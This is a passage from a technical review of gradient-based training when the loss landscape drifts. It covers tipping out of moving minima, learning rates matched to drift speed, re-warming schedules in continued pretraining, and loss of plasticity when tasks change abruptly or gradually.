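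The difficulty is worse for neural networks. Lavin and Ruiz-García (2024), in *Dynamical loss functions shape landscape topography and improve learning*, point out that training typically takes place where only a few directions curve clearly upwards and the rest are nearly flat or even curve downwards. Ding and colleagues instead assume that each minimum is an isolated point with the loss curving upwards all around it. Where the landscape is flat, their guarantee covers only speeds close to zero, but falling behind in a flat direction may barely raise the loss. The rule also assumes that the landscape slides without changing shape, whereas new data will usually reshape it. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each parameter's slope by its recent size, would need a different rule, because a steeper slope does not make them take proportionally larger steps.

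So the one-dimensional rule explains the mechanism, but nobody could read a safe drift speed for a large network off it.

### Noise and finite steps

The calculation so far leaves out mini-batch noise. Noise causes an escape if it carries the parameter over the barrier, in co-moving coordinates, between the point where the parameter trails and the point where it would tip. For the left valley, this barrier is 0.42 without drift, 0.15 at half the critical speed, and zero at the critical speed. The average time to escape grows exponentially with the ratio of barrier to noise, so losing two thirds of the barrier can make a negligible risk of escape significant.

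In the quadratic example, Slyman and Jones ran the ramp 3,000 times at three quarters of the critical rate, with noise of strength 0.15, and 193 runs tipped. With the same noise but no ramp, the expected wait before tipping exceeds 10¹² time units, whereas each run lasted 30. The chance of tipping falls quickly as the ramp slows. Their measure of the forcing the noise must supply along the most likely escape path rises from 0.054 at three quarters of the critical rate to 0.684 at three eighths. At that noise strength, this increase makes the main factor in the escape probability about a million times smaller.

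Ritchie and Sieber mapped the same interaction for a ramp with a total shift of 6. The chance of escape was small when both the speed and the noise were low, and reached about 70% at the critical speed with the strongest noise they tried. So with noise, the probability of escape rises as the drift approaches the critical speed, with no sharp limit. These models apply equally strong noise everywhere, whereas mini-batch noise varies with the data and the parameters. The direction of the effect should therefore carry over to training, but the percentages will not.

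Real training also takes finite steps. For steady drift of d per update to the left, the co-moving rule is

new y = old y − η(y + 2)(y + 1)(y − 1) + d

The parameter can rest only if d is at most 0.631η, the same limit as before, but now the updates must also settle on the resting point. If the curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, is greater than 2/η there, each step overshoots the resting point and lands farther from it than it started. The two-valley curve has a curvature of 3 at the left minimum and 6 at the right one. At any learning rate between 1/3 and 2/3, gradient descent can therefore settle in the left valley but not in the deeper right one, even if the landscape doesn't move.

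With finite steps, a parameter can also lose its minimum while trailing up the outer wall. Suppose η = 0.3 and the landscape moves right, so that a parameter in the left valley trails further left. Gradient flow can keep up at any speed. In gradient descent, the curvature at the trailing point grows with the drift speed and passes 2/η at about 0.57 per update, three times the limit of 0.19 for a landscape moving left. Above about 0.57, the parameter bounces from side to side instead of settling, and a large enough bounce can carry it over the hilltop, as the single step from −3 to −0.6 did.

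Mathematicians have studied tipping in systems that move in steps, though not with network training in mind. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (2019) uses the Ikeda map, a model of light circulating in a ring-shaped cavity. In one example, with the rate set to 2, the solution starts at one state and tips to another. In *Fractals in rate-induced tipping*, the outcome depends fractally on the rate because the unstable state that separates tracking from tipping is a fractal set, not a single point like the hilltop. The step over the hilltop shows that large steps can break up a basin even on the two-valley curve, but it is an open question whether training on a network's loss ever produces such fractal boundaries.

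### When losing a minimum helps

Ding and colleagues looked for a benefit from a moving landscape. In their setting, the movement gets the parameter out of the left valley, the worse of the two, without any extra search. To explain when this works, they treat the push from the drift as a tilt of the landscape, with a slope of α times the drift speed. In the run with α = 0.3 and b = 5, the tilt reaches 1.5, which is above the threshold for removing the left valley (0.631) but below the one for the right valley (2.113). For part of each swing, the tilted landscape therefore has only one valley, near the better minimum.

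They call the better minimum dominant if two conditions hold during some interval. The tilted landscape must slope towards a single resting point near that minimum from everywhere in a region that includes the old minimum's surroundings, and the parameters must be unable to leave the region. They prove that the parameters then jump to the better minimum if the interval is long enough. The required length increases with α and decreases as the slopes towards the resting point get steeper. To stay at the better minimum afterwards, the parameters must also satisfy the tracking guarantee. A large α helps the escape but a small one helps the tracking, so they suggest starting with a large α and reducing it later. In training, this means making updates small or infrequent at first and then letting training speed up.

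A separate result covers only the escape, not where the parameters go afterwards. If a minimum moves faster than the strongest pull anywhere in its basin, for long enough to cover the basin's width, then every starting point in that basin leaves it. The result does not apply to the left valley of the two-valley curve, because that basin extends infinitely far to the left and the pull there has no upper limit.

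Drift pushes the parameter out of valleys with gentle walls and leaves it in valleys with steep ones, regardless of how low their loss is. On the two-valley curve the deeper valley happens to have the steeper wall, but a deeper valley can also have the gentler wall. A wall with a slope of at most 0.5 can rise by nearly 5 over ten units of distance, while a wall with a slope of at most 2 can rise by no more than 2 over one unit. In that case, a tilt of 1 would push the parameter out of the deeper valley and could leave it in the shallower one. Ding and colleagues leave for future work the question of in which problems only the poor minima are easy to lose.

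Some practical problems seem to have this property. In optimal power flow, a grid operator looks for the cheapest way to meet electricity demand within the limits of the network. Ding and colleagues applied their method to such a problem, using California's demand for August 2019. The problem had 16 local minima at the start, and runs from all 16 converged to the best solution. Fattahi, Josz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Absence of Spurious Local Trajectories in Time-varying Nonconvex Optimization*, had found the same on a smaller test network with nine connection points. They started from the best solution and from three poor ones, and solved the problem again every 15 minutes through an average January day. All four paths converged. They also calculated a lower bound on the cost separately, and a path is certain to be optimal whenever its cost equals that bound.

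Fattahi and colleagues also give a case closer to machine learning, recovering a small matrix from a few measurements. With fixed measurements, the problem has one correct solution and one false minimum. When they varied the measurements so that the correct solution moved around a small circle, gradient descent started at the false minimum and gradually moved to the correct solution.

These cases show that change can move a solution out of a poor minimum, but not that the speed of the change was the cause. Neither power-flow example compares the same demand curve at different speeds. The August problem also has many more minima at some later times than at the start, so minima appear as demand changes, and some may disappear. Some of the 16 runs may therefore have left a minimum because it disappeared, not because demand changed quickly. Ding and colleagues' theorems exclude this possibility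 by assuming that every minimum lasts forever.

Their last example is better controlled. They take the Ackley function, a standard test surface with a deep central minimum surrounded by many dips, and slide it rapidly back and forth without changing its shape, so no minimum can vanish. The solution must also stay on a moving curve. With α = 0.2, all 1,000 random starts were tracking the best minimum after two and a half swings. However, the surface suits the method because the surrounding dips are shallow compared with the central minimum.

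### Networks trained on an oscillating loss

Ruiz-García and three colleagues introduced a deliberate version of this for neural networks in *Tilting the playing field* (2021), and Lavin and Ruiz-García develop it further. They start from an ordinary classification loss, the sum of the errors on all training examples, and multiply each example's error by a weight for its class. The weights oscillate so that each class in turn counts for more than the others for T updates. An amplitude A controls how strong the emphasis is. At each changeover, all weights equal 1 and the loss is the ordinary one.

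Their test data are points in a plane that belong to three classes, one for each arm of a spiral. The networks have a single hidden layer of varying width. For the main comparison, they trained 50 networks of each width with the oscillating loss and 50 with the ordinary one, all at a learning rate of 1. They switched the oscillation off for the last cycle to measure both groups under the same loss. The oscillating loss gave higher accuracy on fresh points from the same spiral. The gain was largest for narrow networks, but wide ones improved too. Two variants based on squared error, with 10 networks per width and a learning rate of 0.075, also did better than the standard squared error.

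In one run, with 100 hidden units, T = 5,000 and A = 70, the network descends a valley that sinks and widens during the first half of a period, and its accuracy hardly changes. In the second half, the valley rises and narrows, so the loss increases even though every step goes downhill. When the largest curvature passes 2/η, the network begins to bounce between two walls of the valley, then among four positions, and so on, while its accuracy keeps improving. To test whether 2/η is the relevant limit, Lavin and Ruiz-García varied the learning rate, amplitude and period, with 30 runs for each condition. The curvature at which the bouncing began matched 2/η for all three oscillating losses.

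Most of the evidence suggests that this benefit comes from a mechanism other than rate-induced tipping. The limit of 2/η depends on the frozen landscape and the step size, so a valley that narrows past it becomes unstable however slowly it narrows, which is closer to bifurcation-induced tipping. In the main version, the best solutions also do not move, because a network that makes no errors has zero loss whatever values the oscillating weights take. Ding and colleagues note that changing α cannot dislodge the parameters from a stationary minimum. One of the squared-error variants comes nearer to a moving minimum, because it multiplies the target outputs by the oscillating weights.

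The comparison also does not isolate speed, because it uses only one selected amplitude and period. Lavin and Ruiz-García report that a range of settings helps, but that results can deteriorate when the amplitude and period become too large, and the network may then forget what it had learned. A longer period means a slower change, so excessive speed is unlikely to have caused that failure. The network probably has so long to adapt to one class that it forgets the others.

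## How should the learning rate match the speed of drift?

A higher learning rate lets gradient descent follow a faster minimum, but it also makes training noisier, because a larger step carries more of the mini-batch noise into the parameters. Cutler and colleagues put both effects into one bound. It applies to a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards everywhere and in every direction by at least some positive amount μ. Such a loss has a single minimum and no hilltops. Its curvature must also never exceed a second number, L. Training then satisfies

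average squared lag ≲ (1 − μη)^t × (initial squared lag) + ησ²/μ + (Δ/μη)²

Here t counts the updates, and the learning rate η stays constant. The variance of the slope estimate is at most σ², and the drift speed Δ is an upper limit on the root-mean-square distance the minimum moves per update. The sign ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor that is the same for every problem.

The first term is what remains of the initial error, which shrinks by a factor of 1 − μη at every update. The second term comes from the noise and is proportional to the learning rate. The third comes from the drift. In a bowl of curvature μ, each update closes a fraction μη of the lag while the minimum moves by Δ. The two balance at a lag of Δ/(μη), and the bound contains the square of that lag. Cutler and colleagues could not find a precise reference for the bound, though they suspect that other researchers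 already knew it. They credit Madden and colleagues (2021) with proving that the drift term is tight.

### The best rate for a given drift

After enough updates, only noise and drift remain. Raising η by a small amount h adds hσ²/μ to the noise and removes about 2hΔ²/(μ²η³) from the drift. The total is smallest where the two changes cancel:

best η = (2Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3)

The proof requires η to be at most 1/(2L), so if the formula gives a larger number, the best permitted rate is 1/(2L).

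For μ = σ = 1, L = 10 and Δ = 0.001, the best learning rate is about 0.0126, well below the cap of 0.05. The next table compares it with rates half and twice as large.

| Learning rate | Noise | Drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0252 | 0.0315 |
| 0.0126 | 0.0126 | 0.0063 | 0.0189 |
| 0.0252 | 0.0252 | 0.0016 | 0.0268 |

Halving the learning rate from its optimum increases the error more than doubling it does, because the drift term grows with the inverse square of the rate. When it is unclear how fast the minimum is moving, a rate that is too high is therefore better than one that is too low.

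If the minimum moves eight times as fast, the best rate is four times as high, which here would be 0.0504, just over the cap. At that rate the squared error also quadruples, to about 0.076, so the typical lag only doubles. At the old rate of 0.0126, the squared error would have risen to about 0.42.

If Δ/σ is below √(μ/16L³), which is 0.0079 in this example, noise matters enough that the best learning rate is under the cap and depends on the drift speed. Above that value, the best rate is the cap, so it can no longer rise with the drift, and the lag grows in proportion to the drift speed.

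In the low-drift regime, the best final rate makes slow progress early in training. From a distance of 10 from the minimum, the first term takes about 680 updates to fall to 0.019 at the best rate, but only about 170 at the cap. Staying at the cap would leave too much noise, so Cutler and colleagues lower the rate in stages, each time to the midpoint between the current rate and the best one. Starting from 0.05, the rates are 0.031, 0.022, 0.017 and so on. This schedule reaches the same error floor in fewer updates than a constant rate at the best value. Unlike the usual schedules for a fixed loss, it levels off above zero, because below the best rate the added lag would outweigh the reduction in noise.

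These results describe averages over repeated runs, but a model trained on live data is trained only once. Cutler and colleagues therefore also prove a bound for single runs. Once the initial error has decayed, the error at any chosen update is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant multiple of log(e/δ) times the same floor. The bound assumes that extreme noise and extreme jumps of the minimum are rare.

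### Lag without tipping

The bound contains no critical rate, because faster drift only makes the lag longer. Under strong convexity, the slope at a distance z from the minimum is at least μz. The slope therefore grows without limit, so for any drift speed there is a lag at which the updates keep up. Hoyer-Leitzel and Nadeau's example of a lag that grows forever without tipping is gradient flow on a strongly convex loss.

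In a real basin, by contrast, the slope falls back to zero at the edge. With η = 0.1, in a bowl with the left valley's floor curvature of 3 everywhere, training would lag behind the minimum by 0.21 at a drift of 0.063 per update and by 2.1 at ten times that speed. On the two-valley curve, the lag at 0.063 is 0.45, and at any faster steady drift no lag gives a slope steep enough for training to keep up. The bound is therefore a reasonable guide deep inside a basin, but it doesn't account for the edge.

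Together, the two results suggest that the learning rate that minimises the error leaves a smaller safety margin as the drift speeds up. The critical-speed rule implies a minimum learning rate, equal to the drift per update divided by the steepest slope on the wall. This minimum grows in proportion to the drift speed, while the best rate grows only as the two-thirds power of that speed. For the left valley, with μ = 3 and σ = 1, a drift of 0.001 per update gives a minimum of 0.0016 and a best rate of 0.0087, about 5.5 times the minimum. At eight times that drift, the minimum is 0.013 and the best rate is 0.035, about 2.8 times the minimum. This is only a rough extrapolation, because Cutler and colleagues' theorem does not cover a curve with two valleys.

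An ordinary schedule that decays the learning rate towards zero will eventually make it too low to follow a minimum that keeps drifting at a constant speed. A schedule that is safe on a fixed loss can therefore cause tipping even though the drift never speeds up. A high learning rate doesn't guarantee tracking either, because it increases the noise, which can carry the parameters over the hilltop.

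### How curvature caps the learning rate

As on the two-valley curve, gradient descent can settle in a bowl only if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the curvature. With many parameters, the direction with the highest curvature sets this limit for all of them, while the lag for a given drift speed is longest in the flattest direction.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate the limit on the learning rate η with a bowl whose curvature is 20 along one axis and 1 along the other. Gradient descent converges at η = 0.09 and diverges at η = 0.11. If the minimum of this bowl drifted by 0.01 per update, parameters trained at η = 0.09 would trail it by less than 0.006 when it moved along the steep axis, but by 0.11 when it moved along the flat one. No stable learning rate can bring the lag along the flat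 axis below 0.1. In general, the lag in the flattest direction cannot fall below ΔL/(2μ), where Δ is the drift per update and L and μ are the largest and smallest curvatures, so uneven curvature makes a moving minimum harder to follow.

If the basin has an edge, the upper limit on the learning rate also limits the drift speed that training can follow. Training can settle in the left valley only at learning rates below 2/3 and in the right valley only below 1/3, so it cannot follow a steady drift faster than 0.42 per update in the left valley or 0.70 in the right. Following a faster drift requires more updates per unit of time.

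Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one, relaxes both constraints. Cohen and colleagues show that the common Polyak form raises the highest stable curvature from 2/η to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η at β = 0.9. In a bowl that drifts steadily, momentum also multiplies the lag at a given learning rate by 1 − β. At β = 0.9 the lag is a tenth as long, because nine tenths of each step repeats the previous one.

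In neural networks, the cap itself moves during training. Cohen and colleagues trained networks on the whole data set at every update, which removes batch noise, and tracked the largest curvature. It tended to rise until it reached 2/η and then hovered there. In one small network with η = 0.01, the curvature climbed to 200 and the parameters began to oscillate. The loss spiked about 215 updates later but then continued to fall, though unevenly. In another run, when they lowered the learning rate from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature immediately started rising again.

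A network can therefore tolerate a learning rate somewhat above the limit for a fixed bowl. But a long period at a low rate may lead it into a region too sharply curved for the higher rate it would need if the drift sped up. Cohen and colleagues did not test this on a changing loss. With small random batches, the curvature does not settle at 2/η, although the learning rate and batch size still strongly affect it.

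### Older theories of drifting targets

Signal-processing engineers have long dealt with the same trade-off. Cutler and colleagues trace the early theory to work by Dupač in 1965, and most later studies concern the least-mean-squares algorithm. After each observation, this algorithm changes the weights of a linear predictor by the learning rate times the prediction error times the input, which is gradient descent on the squared error of one example. Recursive least squares and Kalman filtering can also follow moving weights, but each update takes more computation.

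Online optimisation, which studies decisions made one after another as the losses arrive, measures performance by regret. Ordinary regret compares the total loss with that of the best single setting in hindsight. Dynamic regret compares it with the best setting at each moment:

dynamic regret = sum over all updates of (loss at the current parameters − lowest possible loss at that moment)

Cutler and colleagues cite a result by Mokhtari and colleagues (2016) that, for strongly convex losses, the dynamic regret of gradient descent is at most C(1 + D), where C is a constant and D is the total distance the minimum travels. This bound does not depend on the number of updates, so if the minimum travels the same distance over more updates, the bound on the average regret per update is lower. Like the squared-lag bound, it has no threshold at which tracking fails.

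The target can also move too fast for any method to learn it accurately. In the setting of Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts by Minimizing Disagreements*, a learner has to predict whether random examples belong to a set that gradually changes. The speed of change is the probability that two successive versions of the set disagree about a random example. If the learner may err with probability at most ε, the fastest change that any algorithm can tolerate is

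a constant × ε²/d

Here d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of points that the available sets can split in every possible way. Helmbold and Long proved this limit for half-spaces and for boxes aligned with the axes, and it holds even with unlimited computing power. Halving the permitted error cuts the tolerable speed to a quarter. Their earlier paper, *Tracking Drifting Concepts Using Random Examples* (1991), gave a general but computationally inefficient method that comes within a factor of about ln(1/ε) of the limit.

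"Tolerable" means something different here than in tipping theory. Solving the formula for ε shows that the error grows with the square root of the drift speed. The learner gets gradually worse and can recover when the drift slows, because the limit comes from how little information outdated examples contain about the current target. A network could reach this limit without leaving its basin, and it could also tip while the data still contained enough information to follow the target.

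In *Statistical Mechanics of Online Learning of Drifting Concepts*, Vicente, Kinouchi and Caticha calculated the typical error, rather than the worst case, for a perceptron, a simple classifier that answers yes or no according to the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. A "student" perceptron sees each example once and learns from the answers of a "teacher" perceptron whose weights drift. With very many weights, random fluctuations average out and the student's error follows an exact equation.

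If the teacher's weights wander at random with a small drift strength D, the best algorithm's error settles at about 0.45 × D^(1/3). The ordinary perceptron rule with a fixed learning rate does worse, with an error that scales as D^(1/5). Making D a thousand times smaller therefore cuts the error tenfold for the best algorithm but only fourfold for the fixed-rate rule. Vicente and colleagues also studied a teacher that always moves directly away from the student. The exponents then fall to 1/4 and 1/8, so slowing the drift helps even less. The best algorithm makes large corrections when the student's error is large and smaller ones as the error falls. It therefore speeds up after a change without being given the drift speed, but it requires an estimate of the student's error.

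### Letting the rate respond to drift

Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, derive a similar rule for linear regression. Let v be the estimated squared lag, B the batch size, d the number of parameters and σ² the variance of the noise in the labels. Their rate is

η = vB/((d + 1)v + σ²d)

up to a chosen maximum. It minimises the next change in an upper bound on the squared lag. In one of their settings, with B = d = 100, σ = 2 and a maximum of 0.1, a squared lag of 1 calls for the maximum, a squared lag of 0.1 for a rate of about 0.024, and a squared lag of 0.01 for about 0.0025. Each movement of the minimum raises v and therefore the rate.

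Without drift, the rule eventually lowers the learning rate in proportion to 1/t, as a conventional schedule does. Continuous drift keeps the rate raised. If the minimum instead jumps once every 40 updates, the rate returns to its maximum at each jump and then falls.

The rule depends on how far the minimum moves. When that distance is unobservable, Fahrbach and colleagues substitute a running average of how far the parameters have moved. This substitute could fail when the minimum moves fast but the learning rate is low, because the parameters then barely move, so the drift looks slow and the rate stays low. The average also counts movement caused by noise as drift.

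Fahrbach and colleagues trained a two-parameter model whose best weights start at (1, 0) and jump along a spiral every 100 updates. They used constant learning rates of 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 and a batch of one example. The highest rate produced the most erratic path but the lowest regret, because the weights caught up fastest after each jump.

For non-convex losses, Fahrbach and colleagues redefine regret as the sum of the squared slopes at the current parameters. The best schedule under their bound again uses higher learning rates when the loss changes faster. But the slope is zero at every local minimum, good or bad. A run that tips into another basin and settles there accumulates no further regret, so the theory doesn't guarantee that training will stay in a particular basin.

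A test of the advice used a simulated stream of mouse pancreas cells. A small network had to identify four cell types from ten gene-expression readings while the mix of types changed in four stages over 600 updates. Training with the Adam optimiser diverged at a starting learning rate of 0.1. A starting rate of 0.01 gave the lowest regret, ahead of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.03. Resetting Adam at the start of each stage, which increases its step size, reduced the regret further.

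Fahrbach and colleagues conclude that models without such increases get stuck in local minima. Their evidence is that regret accumulates at different speeds in the last two stages of the runs with a starting rate of 0.03. That difference does not identify a local minimum or show that a run entered one. The relationship between gene expression and cell type stayed the same, so one good set of parameters could have worked for all four stages. The experiment supports the claim that the increases speed up adaptation after a shift, but it is weak evidence that models without them get stuck in local minima.

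### Raising the rate again in a trained network

A network's learning rate can fall in effect even if its set value, η, stays constant. In many networks with normalisation layers, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves the output unchanged, so only the size of a step relative to the weights matters. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, call this relative size the effective learning rate. For gradient descent it is η divided by the square of the weights' norm (their overall size), and for Adam it is η divided by the norm. If the norm doubles, the effective rate falls to a quarter of its earlier value under gradient descent and to half under Adam.

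Lyle and colleagues rescale the weights to their original size after each update and periodically raise the learning rate again, which they call re-warming. They can raise it on a fixed schedule or when a detector registers a sudden change in the loss.

A network trained on part of a data set and then on all of it often ends up less accurate on new examples than one trained on everything from the start. Lyle and colleagues tested their method on this problem. They trained image classifiers on 10%, 50% or 100% of the CIFAR-10 photographs for 70 passes, then on the full set for another 70, with five random seeds for each. With both rescaling and re-warming, final accuracy no longer depended on the size of the first set. Removing either one made the results worse. The method also worked when the re-warming schedule did not line up with the arrival of the new data.

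In a second test, Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 117, using a fifth of all possible sums. Such networks can memorise their training examples quickly and learn the general rule much later, a delay known as grokking. The researchers kept the learning rate too low for generalisation for up to several hundred thousand updates, then raised it. The network generalised when they raised the rate to 0.01, but not when they raised it to 0.001. This shows that a higher rate can reorganise an established solution, but because the data never changed, it doesn't show that a higher rate helps a network follow a moving one.

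Lyle and colleagues suggest that a high enough learning rate exceeds the limit set by the curvature of the current basin, so the optimiser can jump out. They measured changes in the networks' features, however, not whether the parameters crossed into another basin. In the photograph experiment, the aim is to leave the basin, because the first phase of training has left the network with features that generalise poorly. Tracking a moving minimum requires staying in its basin, so raising the rate helps only while it remains below the curvature limit.

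Cycling the learning rate gave mixed results in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and its own behaviour changes the data. On Atari games with frequent updates, cycling the rate between 1 × 10⁻⁶ and 6.25 × 10⁻⁵ often improved scores but was unstable in some games, including Seaquest and Krull. Stopping the cycles after 40 million frames and continuing at a constant rate gave large, consistent improvements. With less frequent updates, repeated cycles did about as well as a single decay, so time spent at a suitable rate may matter more there than raising the rate again.

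### Continued pretraining of language models

Developers of language models have to choose a learning rate when they take a model whose rate has already decayed and train it on new text. According to *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues raised the rate again and mixed in a small share of the old data. Models with 405 million and 10 billion parameters learned the new text with almost no loss of performance on the old. Because the two methods were used together, the result does not show what raising the rate achieves alone.

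The second warm-up is usually gradual too. In the language-model experiments in *FIRE* (2026), the learning rate rises from 0 to 6 × 10⁻⁴ over the first tenth of the second phase, then falls to a tenth of that peak.

The best peak learning rate may be far lower when the model has abilities worth keeping. *Efficient-DLM* (2025) converts models that predict the next word into diffusion language models, which fill in masked words across a passage. In tests with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 25 billion tokens (words or word fragments), a starting rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ worked best. Higher rates damaged the original abilities, and lower ones did not adapt the model enough to the new task. This resembles the trade-off in Cutler and colleagues' bound, but the harm from a high rate here is forgetting, which their bound does not include.

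The most detailed evidence comes from *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026), which reports more than 250 training runs. The main model has 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematical text. The runs varied when the mathematical text was introduced and whether it started abruptly at a fixed share or rose gradually from zero. The total amount of mathematical text stayed the same within each comparison.

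The best data schedule depended on the learning rate. In the comparison of abrupt schedules, introducing the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better when the rate declined throughout the second phase. With a constant rate, saving all of it for a last, mathematics-only stage gave the lowest final loss on mathematics. Much of this reversal occurs because mathematics that arrives only at the end of the decline can hardly move the parameters. If the rate falls steadily to nearly zero, the sum of the learning rates over the last tenth of the phase is about a twentieth of what it would be at a constant rate.

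Delaying the decay until well after the mathematics had arrived worked better. In all 19 sets of runs that varied the timing, the best decay took up only the last 10–40% of the period that included mathematics. For the main model, this was 40% with an abrupt introduction and 20% with a gradual one. The gradual introduction takes twice as long to use the same amount of mathematics, so the two decays lasted about the same number of updates. At the 10% budget, with pure mathematics at the end, both took up the last 4% of the second phase.

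These results fit the idea that training needs a high learning rate while it adapts and a low one afterwards to remove the noise. They do not show that a model lost track of a basin. In the paper's theory, the minimum does not move, because the quadratic losses for web text and mathematics differ only in curvature. The best data schedule still depends on the learning rate.

Changing the objective more gradually can also make training more stable at a given learning rate. *Stable-DiffCoder* (2026), which likewise turns a next-word model into a diffusion model, notes that such conversions are very sensitive to the learning rate. It attributes the instability to changes in how words attend to one another, the difficulty of filling in heavily masked text, and the weights in the new loss. A warm-up phase before the full new loss made the training loss and gradient size much steadier.

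## Do networks cope better when tasks change gradually?

Loss of plasticity can leave a network worse at learning its next task than an untrained network. It differs from forgetting, which is a fall in performance on old tasks. The network may fail to fit its new training data (loss of trainability), or it may fit them but do badly on unseen examples (loss of generalisability). *Understanding Plasticity in Neural Networks* (Lyle, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) measures loss of plasticity by training a copy of the network for 2,000 updates on random new targets and comparing its average final loss with that of an untrained network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports severe loss of plasticity over thousands of tasks built from ImageNet photographs.

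The usual tests change tasks abruptly. In one, the network memorises random labels for a set of images, and then new random labels replace them between one update and the next. In another, each task has its own random pixel order, which is used to shuffle every image. Liu and Mou asked how much of the decline comes from the abruptness.

### Three ways to smooth a change

All three of their methods use a coefficient α that rises from 0 to 1 in equal increments.

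In the random-label tasks, the labels change gradually. Each label gives a probability for every class, and an ordinary label puts all the probability on one class. As α goes from 0 to 0.5, the old label changes into a uniform distribution, and from 0.5 to 1 that distribution changes into the new label. With ten classes, the old class has a probability of 0.55 at α = 0.25 and each other class has 0.05. At α = 0.5 every class has 0.1, so the labels carry no information about the images.

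For shuffled pixels, they average the inputs. Each pixel is (1 − α) times its value in the old shuffle plus α times its value in the new one, so the halfway image looks like a double exposure.

Both methods need each old example to have a counterpart in the new task, but task sampling does not. It builds each intermediate data set from a share 1 − α of the old examples and a share α of the new ones, so at α = 0.3 a set of 1,000 would contain 700 old examples and 300 new ones.

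Liu and Mou divided each transition into 50 increments and averaged results over five random seeds. They tested a four-layer perceptron (a fully connected network), ResNet-18 (an image classifier with 11 million parameters), and a cut-down version of the T5-small language model. In their cipher task, each output letter depends on secret values assigned to the current and previous input letters, so the network can learn a rule that works on new text.

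| Task | Network | Abrupt changes | Gradual changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels, MNIST digits | perceptron | training accuracy falls from 100% to chance within 50 tasks | slight loss after task 35 |
| Random labels, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | trainability declines | label blending largely preserves it |
| Random text pairs | T5-small | training score declines | task sampling preserves it best |
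| Shuffled pixels, EMNIST characters | perceptron | test accuracy falls by about 10% over 100 tasks | highest accuracy at task 100 |
| Letter cipher | T5-small | test score falls to 20% after 50 tasks | task sampling preserves it |

The shuffled-pixel effect is mild, probably because the network can reuse much of what it has learned about images. Existing remedies for abrupt change, such as penalising large weights, also worked well in this case. That penalty kept ResNet-18 at near-perfect training accuracy through abrupt relabelling of both larger image sets, though it did not help the perceptron. Abrupt change alone is therefore not enough to cause the decline.

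Liu and Mou varied the increment on the MNIST and cipher tasks to test the effect of abruptness more finely. With an increment of 1, accuracy dropped markedly after 20 tasks on MNIST and after 12 on the cipher. An increment of 0.5 helped somewhat, 0.1 and 0.05 helped more, and 0.02 kept accuracy nearly perfect.

### Why small steps keep the parameters in the basin

Liu and Mou explain these results with a theorem about moving basins. The theorem assumes that the loss is strongly convex within a distance r of the minimum. Gradient descent that starts in this region with a small enough learning rate stays there and converges to the minimum.

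One small change of task then replaces the loss f(x) with f(Wx), where W is a matrix close to the identity. Such a matrix slightly stretches or rotates the parameter space. If the old minimum was at x\*, the new one is at W⁻¹x\*, and the region around it has a radius of at least r(1 − ε), with

ε = (r − c)/(r − c + ‖x\*‖)

Here ‖x\*‖ is the distance of the old minimum from the origin, and c is a number between 0 and r that controls how closely training must approach the old minimum before the task changes.

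For instance, take r = 1, c = 0.5 and ‖x\*‖ = 10. Then ε is about 0.048 and the new region has a radius of at least 0.952. The theorem requires the parameters to be within c(1 − ε) = 0.476 of the old minimum, and its limit on W ensures that the minimum moves by no more than 0.476. The parameters are then at most 0.952 from the new minimum, which is just inside the new region. Gradient descent takes them close to the new minimum, and the same argument covers the next change. By repeating it, training can follow a minimum through a large total change, provided every step is small enough. (The guaranteed radius can shrink at each step, so later steps may have to be smaller.)

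This is the discrete form of the tracking condition, which requires that the minimum move no further in one step than the basin's radius minus the remaining lag. The theorem sets no speed limit because it lets training converge after every step, but the number of updates this takes implies one. In a bowl where each update closes 1% of the lag, reducing the lag from 0.952 to 0.476 takes 69 updates, so the minimum can move by about 0.007 per update. Ding and colleagues' guarantee for continuous drift gives a limit of 0.01 per update in a bowl of radius 1 with the same pull.

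The theorem shows that small steps are sufficient for tracking the minimum. It does not show that large steps make a network leave its basin, or that a network that leaves ends up in a worse one. It also assumes part of its conclusion. The loss at the minimum is the same for f(Wx) as for f(x), so a network that tracks the minimum must do as well on the new task as on the old one.

Blending labels breaks this assumption. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a network can bring its loss close to zero on ordinary labels, but at α = 0.5 the lowest possible loss is ln 10, about 2.30. No sequence of changes of the form f(Wx) can raise the minimum in that way. The halfway minimum is not an isolated point either, because every network that gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every image is optimal. The perceptron's normalisation layers also give every minimum a flat direction, along which the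 weights can grow without changing the output, so local strong convexity fails. Liu and Mou acknowledge that their assumptions may not hold for all real tasks. The theorem is best read as an explanation of how gradual change could help, and the experiments as separate evidence that it does.

### More updates and softer labels

The gradual runs may also have received more training. On MNIST, Liu and Mou used 5,120 images in batches of 512 and trained for 240 passes "per task", which is 2,400 updates. They don't state whether the 50 stages of a transition split these updates, leaving 48 for each stage, or get 2,400 each. In the second case, a gradual transition takes 120,000 updates, and the test of different increments compares runs with 1, 2, 10, 20 and 50 times as much training. The second case fits better with the theorem's requirement that training converge at every stage.

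Extra training could push the result either way. It gives the network more time to fit the new labels, but *Directions of Curvature as an Explanation for Loss of Plasticity* (2023) cites evidence that more updates on a first task slow learning on the next.

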